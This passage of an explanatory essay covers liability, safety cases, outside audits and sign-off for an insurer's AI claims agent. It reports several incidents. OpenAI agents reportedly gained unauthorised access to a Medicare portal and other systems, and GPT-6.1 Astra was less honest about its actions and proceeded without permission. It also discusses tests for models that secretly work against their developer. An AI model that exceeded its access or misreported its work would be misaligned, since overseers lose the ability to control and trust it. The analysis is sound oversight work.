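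The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would be hard to avoid. A firm that saves money by using software to answer customers should not be able to deny responsibility for the answers.

The case does not settle whether a firm is liable if it was careful. Suppose the claims agent emails other insurers and wrongly accuses a repair company of fraud. The repair company has no contract with the insurer, and in many such cases it would have to show that the insurer was careless. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to pay however careful it had been. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe strict liability for deployers as an open question. They also argue that a firm cannot defend itself by calling its agent unpredictable. Negligence law generally asks whether someone could foresee the kind of harm,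 not exactly how it would happen, and published incidents already show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

### Decisions by public bodies

An insurer can let almost anyone settle its claims, but a public body has only the powers the law gives it, and its officials may delegate those powers only if the law allows it.

During the Second World War, an official requisitioned a food factory, and its owners objected that the minister had not considered the matter personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that responsible officials can normally exercise a minister's powers, since no minister could make every decision alone. In law, the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

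The principle has limits even for people. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. The law had required the Secretary of State to consider his detention personally, and a junior minister had done it instead.

*Carltona* does not obviously extend to software. The court assumed that a minister would choose suitably senior officials and answer for that choice. A department can choose software carefully, but it cannot discipline an agent or ask it to account honestly for what it did. An official who uses an agent's advice and then decides has exercised the power herself. But if she accepts 200 recommendations an hour without reading them, a court might conclude that nobody with the power made those decisions.

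An Australian court considered a similar problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer had entered details into a system that generated letters from a template. The resulting letter appeared to tell Mr Pintarich that paying about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. By two to one, the court held that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires a mental process and the officer had not gone through one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to change as technology does.

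Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer, while the Australian tax office did not have to honour its own letter. If an AI agent decided benefit claims alone, the majority's reasoning in the tax case could mean that a refusal is not a decision. This might help a claimant by making the refusal invalid, or it might leave her with nothing to appeal against.

Legislation can remove some of this doubt. Australian social security law allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. But such a law does not make the decisions lawful in other respects. Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients based on their annual income averaged across the year. The method was simple arithmetic that anyone could have checked. In September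 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

Newer laws concentrate on the rights of the person affected. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but they must tell the person about the decision and let her comment, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. It governs the use of personal data, so a public body still needs a legal power to make the decision. In Australia, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies.

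In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. An organisation can do that even with an opaque model by changing one fact and running the case again, although a model whose answers vary would need several runs.

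### Recovering the loss from the developer

After the insurer has paid its claimants, it may try to recover the money from the model's supplier, but its contract will probably limit how much it can get. OpenAI's 2025 terms for business customers, for example, generally capped each legal claim at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the insurer paid 10 cents for each insurance claim the model handled, its annual bill would be $52,800. A cap at that amount would cover about 26 wrong payments of $2,000.

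Model developers have a fair argument for capping their liability. They charge a few cents for each task and do not know whether a customer will use the answer to draft a birthday card or refuse a claim. A company that builds agents for insurers knows much more about the risk, and the insurer should press it for a higher cap. But if that company buys its model under the usual liability cap, it would have to cover most of a large loss itself, which might bankrupt a small company.

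A cap in the insurer's contract does not bind claimants, who never agreed to it. They would still struggle to sue the developer, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. They allow claims for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for an underpaid insurance claim.

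Insurance may not cover the harm an AI system does. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, has offered general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. But in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A buyer needs good test results for such cover, because otherwise nobody can say what performance to expect.

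According to Mondaq, the FCA recommends considering cyber insurance. That might help after an attack on the agent, but a policy against hacking may not cover an agent that misreads claims. Before launch, an approver should find out which losses the insurer using the agent would bear alone. Regulators will not accept a vendor's mistake as an excuse, since the FCA's position, according to Lewis Silkin, is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to technology vendors or language models.

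Some American cases could shift more responsibility back to suppliers. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling in *Mobley v Workday* that let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which supplies software for screening applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its AI agents, including the Hugging Face incident. In that case, which has barely begun, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

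### Proving that the computer was wrong

Legal rights are of little use to people who cannot show that a system failed. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices of offences such as theft and false accounting, in cases that relied on faulty data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself and insisted that Horizon was reliable, even though staff at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, kept records of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash convictions in bulk.

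A 1999 change to the law of evidence had made it easier for prosecutors in England and Wales to rely on computer records. Before then, they had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. People accused of stealing from their own branches could rarely produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption, but this did not itself change the law.

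Horizon was ordinary software, and people who knew about its errors could have disclosed them. The presumption makes even less sense for an opaque model, because a language model can work exactly as its developer intended and still give a wrong answer. If the insurer accused a claimant of fraud because of something its agent wrote, a court should want to know how often the agent is wrong about fraud. The insurer should have to produce those figures, because the claimant has no way to measure them.

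The people affected also need to know that something happened. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and disclosure was delayed. Until somebody discloses an incident like that, patients cannot ask whether it affected their records, and evidence may disappear. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the FCA has said firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Those reports go to the regulator, so the insurer would have to write separately to the people it had underpaid.

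### Questions that remain open

Courts appear not to have settled several of the questions that matter most to an approver.

| Question | Closest case | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| What are reasonable steps for a manager whose system nobody can explain? | The PRA's fine for TSB's chief information officer | It concerned ordinary software, and he settled with the regulator |
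| Must a firm pay for harm by its agent even if it was careful? | *Moffatt v Air Canada* | The tribunal found that the airline had been careless |
| Can an AI agent exercise an official's power if no statute allows it? | *Pintarich* | It concerned a template letter, and the judges disagreed |
| Is the supplier of an AI system liable to the people its customers use it on? | *Mobley v Workday* | The 2024 ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead |
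| When is a developer liable for what its agents do without instructions? | California's case against OpenAI | The state filed it in November 2026 |

The insurer's approver can plan despite most of this uncertainty, because the insurer owes its claimants the correct payment whatever the courts decide about AI. The senior manager responsible for claims is less certain about her own position. Her best protection is a record, made at the time, of what she asked, what evidence she received and why she thought it was enough.

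## What an adequate sign-off would contain

The record that protects a senior manager is even more useful if she writes it before deciding and other people can find its flaws. It can be a safety case, the kind of written argument that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires for its most capable models. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

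### Claim, argument, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. "The agent is safe" is too vague because almost no result would contradict it.

| Part | For the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next six months, this version will get fewer than 0.1% of household payments wrong |
| Argument | The trial claims resemble those to come, the agent will not change, and the reviewers can recognise a wrong payment |
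| Evidence | No wrong payments in a trial of 3,000 claims |
| Defeaters | A new kind of claim arrives, the vendor changes the model, or the reviewers misread the policy in the same way as the agent |

A defeater is a fact that would undermine the argument. Some defeaters show that the claim is false, as 500 wrong payments in a month would. Others only remove the reason for believing it. If the reviewers and the agent both misread the exclusion for gradual water damage, the trial still shows 3,000 correct payments, but nobody can rely on that figure. This second kind is easy to overlook because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

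*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal did not cover companies that build products on those models, so the insurer would have to write its own safety case.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that the company should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match.

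The documents would explain how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee would then look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk independently and write a dissent report, to which the training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the case, OpenAI would start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

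The veto is a real change, because OpenAI's leadership could previously reject its safety group's advice. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power is not confined to one level of management. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

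OpenAI put part of the proposal into practice within about six weeks. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that runs agents must now have an approved safety case linked to it in Control Room, OpenAI's shutdown system. Software can check for this approval, but it can't confirm that anyone read the case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct.

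In the years before the crash, BAE Systems had prepared a safety case on the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence, to find hazards like this one. When BAE presented the work as complete in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE had not told the ministry how many remained. The ministry's project team accepted the work without proper scrutiny, and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed it off without reading BAE's reports. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years.

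OpenAI's dissent report might have helped here. Anyone assigned to find flaws could have counted the open hazards in BAE's own files. A veto would probably have made no difference, because the people holding it would also have believed the aircraft was safe.

The Nimrod was also easier to examine than a language model. An engineer could look at the duct, see how close it was to the fuel and work out what a leak would do. Nobody can make a complete list of the ways a large model might go wrong, so even an honest and thorough safety case for a model will be less conclusive.

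Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more general objection in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they would find more by trying to show that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended calling them "risk cases" and making them much shorter. One failure cannot show how often safety cases work, and there seems to be little measured evidence that they make systems safer. Their more modest benefit is that other people can see which step of the reasoning to dispute.

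### Who examines the case

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE, but this did not help because QinetiQ did not check BAE's work. Even a diligent examiner may achieve little if the organisation can cut her pay, restrict what she sees or ignore her findings.

Rosenbacke and colleagues take their standard of independence from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. They propose that AI developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own examiners. At the insurer, the validator's budget could come from the board instead of the head of claims.

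On 16 November OpenAI signed detailed agreements on access with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) gives the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
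| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An insurer could copy most of these terms into a contract with an outside tester.

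As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They also fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

The power to block is rarer still. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor that could halt a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. They would add time limits and a fast appeal because the supervisor can also be wrong. Having the power to block does not guarantee that a supervisor will use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had strong powers over it, but the bank still collapsed in 2023.

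### Audit levels, laws and promises

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The level indicates how much confidence to place in the audit's findings, not how safe the company is. A clean result at the lowest level may therefore be less reassuring than a more demanding audit that found faults which were then fixed.

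California has begun to build a legal framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. Its governor signed two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. An earlier version of AB 1405 focused on auditors, who would have had to register with a state agency. Registration helps a buyer find an auditor who can be held accountable, but does not by itself require any company to hire one.

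President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. A company with several voluntary commitments can choose which one to be judged by, but someone else can make that choice when the commitments are set by law or contract.

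### Four tests for a sign-off

Rosenbacke and colleagues use four criteria to tell a real arrangement from a reassuring description: a named person who is responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement takes effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested in front of an independent observer. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the organisation should admit it.

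Most of the support for these tests comes from other fields.

| Test | Comparison | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Surgeons, pilots and auditors sign for their decisions | None that naming an owner makes a system safer |
| A date, and for agents an expiry date | Some laws lapse unless legislators renew them | Weak; it comes mostly from vendors' surveys |
| A measurable number | Banks publish how much capital they hold | Fairly good; Anthropic's planted commands revealed how few dangerous requests people refuse |
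| A stop used or rehearsed | Any worker on a Toyota production line can halt it | Direct, though from a single incident |

On 20 September, an OpenAI training run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer saw an alert. It should have stopped automatically. OpenAI admitted that the run's failure to stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A rehearsal might have exposed both the fault and the confusion.

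Control Room has a date, 9 November, and a number, its 35-second limit. It does less well on the last criterion, since CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor how often it has used the system to stop a job.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their comparisons are "principles, not proof", and disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions. They acknowledge that naming people can backfire. A surgeon, for example, may refuse the sickest patients to keep her death rate low. They would therefore judge the owner on disclosing the evidence and answering warnings, even if the outcome was bad.

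### A one-page sign-off for the claims agent

The following page passes all four tests. The names, dates and results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Joan Pritchard, chief operations officer, approves the agent from 1 March 2027 |
| Purpose | To pay household claims of up to $2,000 faster and leave handlers more time for disputed ones |
| System covered | The model version, instructions and tools used in the trial |
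| Evidence | No wrong payments in 3,000 claims, so fewer than 0.1% wrong with 95% confidence; handlers got 30 of the same claims wrong |
| Fairness | In 400 pairs of letters with the same facts, the agent paid less on the version in poor English 6 times and more 7 times |
| Unknown | How often a persistent fraudster would succeed; how the agent handles damage too rare to appear in the trial |
| Limits | $2,000 a claim and $200,000 an hour; no power to refuse; offers below 80% of the amount claimed go to a handler |
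| Checks | A handler reads the claims that a second model flags, and 20 others a day; software plants five errors a day |
| Reasons to withdraw approval | Three wrong payments in a month among the 20 a day, or handlers catching under 40% of planted errors |
| Challenge | The validator raised six objections, and four led to changes |
| Dissent | The head of the handlers' team: "If the agent stops, 25 handlers cannot cope." Reply: agreed; a contract for temporary help by 1 June, or the approval ends |
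| Expiry | 31 August 2027, unless Pritchard renews it |
| Stop | Any handler can pause the agent, and only Pritchard can restart it; in a rehearsal on 12 February, which an outside auditor watched, the last payment went out four minutes after the order |

The threshold of three wrong payments comes from the trial. The handler checks about 440 randomly chosen payments a month. If the agent still got 0.1% of payments wrong, she would find three or more errors in only about 1% of months.

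The sign-off should include dissent because organisations can receive a warning and not act on it. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule. Recording the warning on a form might not have changed their minds, but someone would have had to sign that reply as the reason for going ahead.

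People must also feel safe writing the dissent. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. OpenAI says they broke rules on sensitive information and denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and employees deciding whether to object may not be able to either. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose keeping objectors' names out of the public record. At the insurer, a junior handler could object through the validator.

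### A finding that should lead to refusal

Suppose the comparison of letters had come out differently, with the agent paying less on the version in poor English 52 times and more 8 times. If the writing made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100 million trials. The 8 pairs that went the other way suggest that some of the variation is random. Subtracting 8 from 52 to allow for this leaves 44, or 11% of the pairs, which would mean about 240 underpaid claimants a month among the 2,200 who write poor English.

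The trial of 3,000 claims could still have found no problems. If experienced handlers would consider anything from $540 to $600 reasonable for a broken window, a reviewer who sees only a $540 payment has no reason to object. The unfairness is visible only when that payment is compared with $600 paid for the same damage to a claimant who wrote a better letter.

Pritchard should refuse to approve this version, because a 10% cut would not breach any of the limits in her sign-off. Sending the affected claimants to handlers would require software to judge people's English and make those claimants wait longer than everyone else. The refusal should state what would change her mind, such as a new version that passes the same test on letters that were not used to develop it.

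OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Both faults weaken other safeguards. People cannot supervise an agent well if its account of its own actions is unreliable, and a requirement to ask permission protects nobody if the agent ignores it. Refusal was easier because OpenAI already had a better-behaved model on sale.

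### Cost, delay and other objections

Testing would cost small insurers more per claim. If reviewing a claim takes 15 minutes and a handler costs $80 an hour, a trial of 3,000 claims costs $60,000. Spread over a year, that is about 11 cents a claim for this insurer, but $2.50 for one that handles 2,000 claims a month. The small insurer could test 300 claims for $6,000, but even if it found no wrong payments, there could still be as many as 20 a month, ten times the rate that the larger trial allows. It could lower the agent's spending limit to compensate, or share a trial with other small insurers that use the same agent and similar policies. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect shared services to narrow the gap between large and small AI developers without closing it, and the same is probably true of insurers.

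Delay can be more expensive than the trial. At 15 minutes a claim, the agent might have saved about $1.6 million in handlers' time during eight weeks of validation, before subtracting its own cost. Developers also face delays. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security significantly delayed its research and added significant costs. The insurer could recover part of the money by approving the agent for small payments first. If half of all claims are below $500, letting the agent pay those after four weeks would save about $400,000. The insurer would gain most of that, while claimants would bear any underpayments, so the comparison of letters should come before even this first step.

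The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, in The News International, reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has resigned. He argues that new rules are not enough and thinks the company rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. His experience writing such documents gives the objection weight. A short form makes neglect easier to spot, particularly if someone regularly picks one entry and tries to reproduce it, by re-marking 50 of the trial claims or pressing the pause button. But it cannot give a hurried approver the time or the wish to read it.

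Refusing a system can also do harm. In the invented sign-off, handlers got 1% of claims wrong, or 440 a month, compared with at most 44 for the agent. An approver who rejected the agent because it wasn't perfect would leave about 400 more people a month with the wrong payment. She should judge the agent against the handlers it would replace, including on the test with the letters. If handlers also paid less to claimants who wrote in poor English, refusing the agent would not protect those claimants, and the insurer would have a problem to fix whether or not it used AI.
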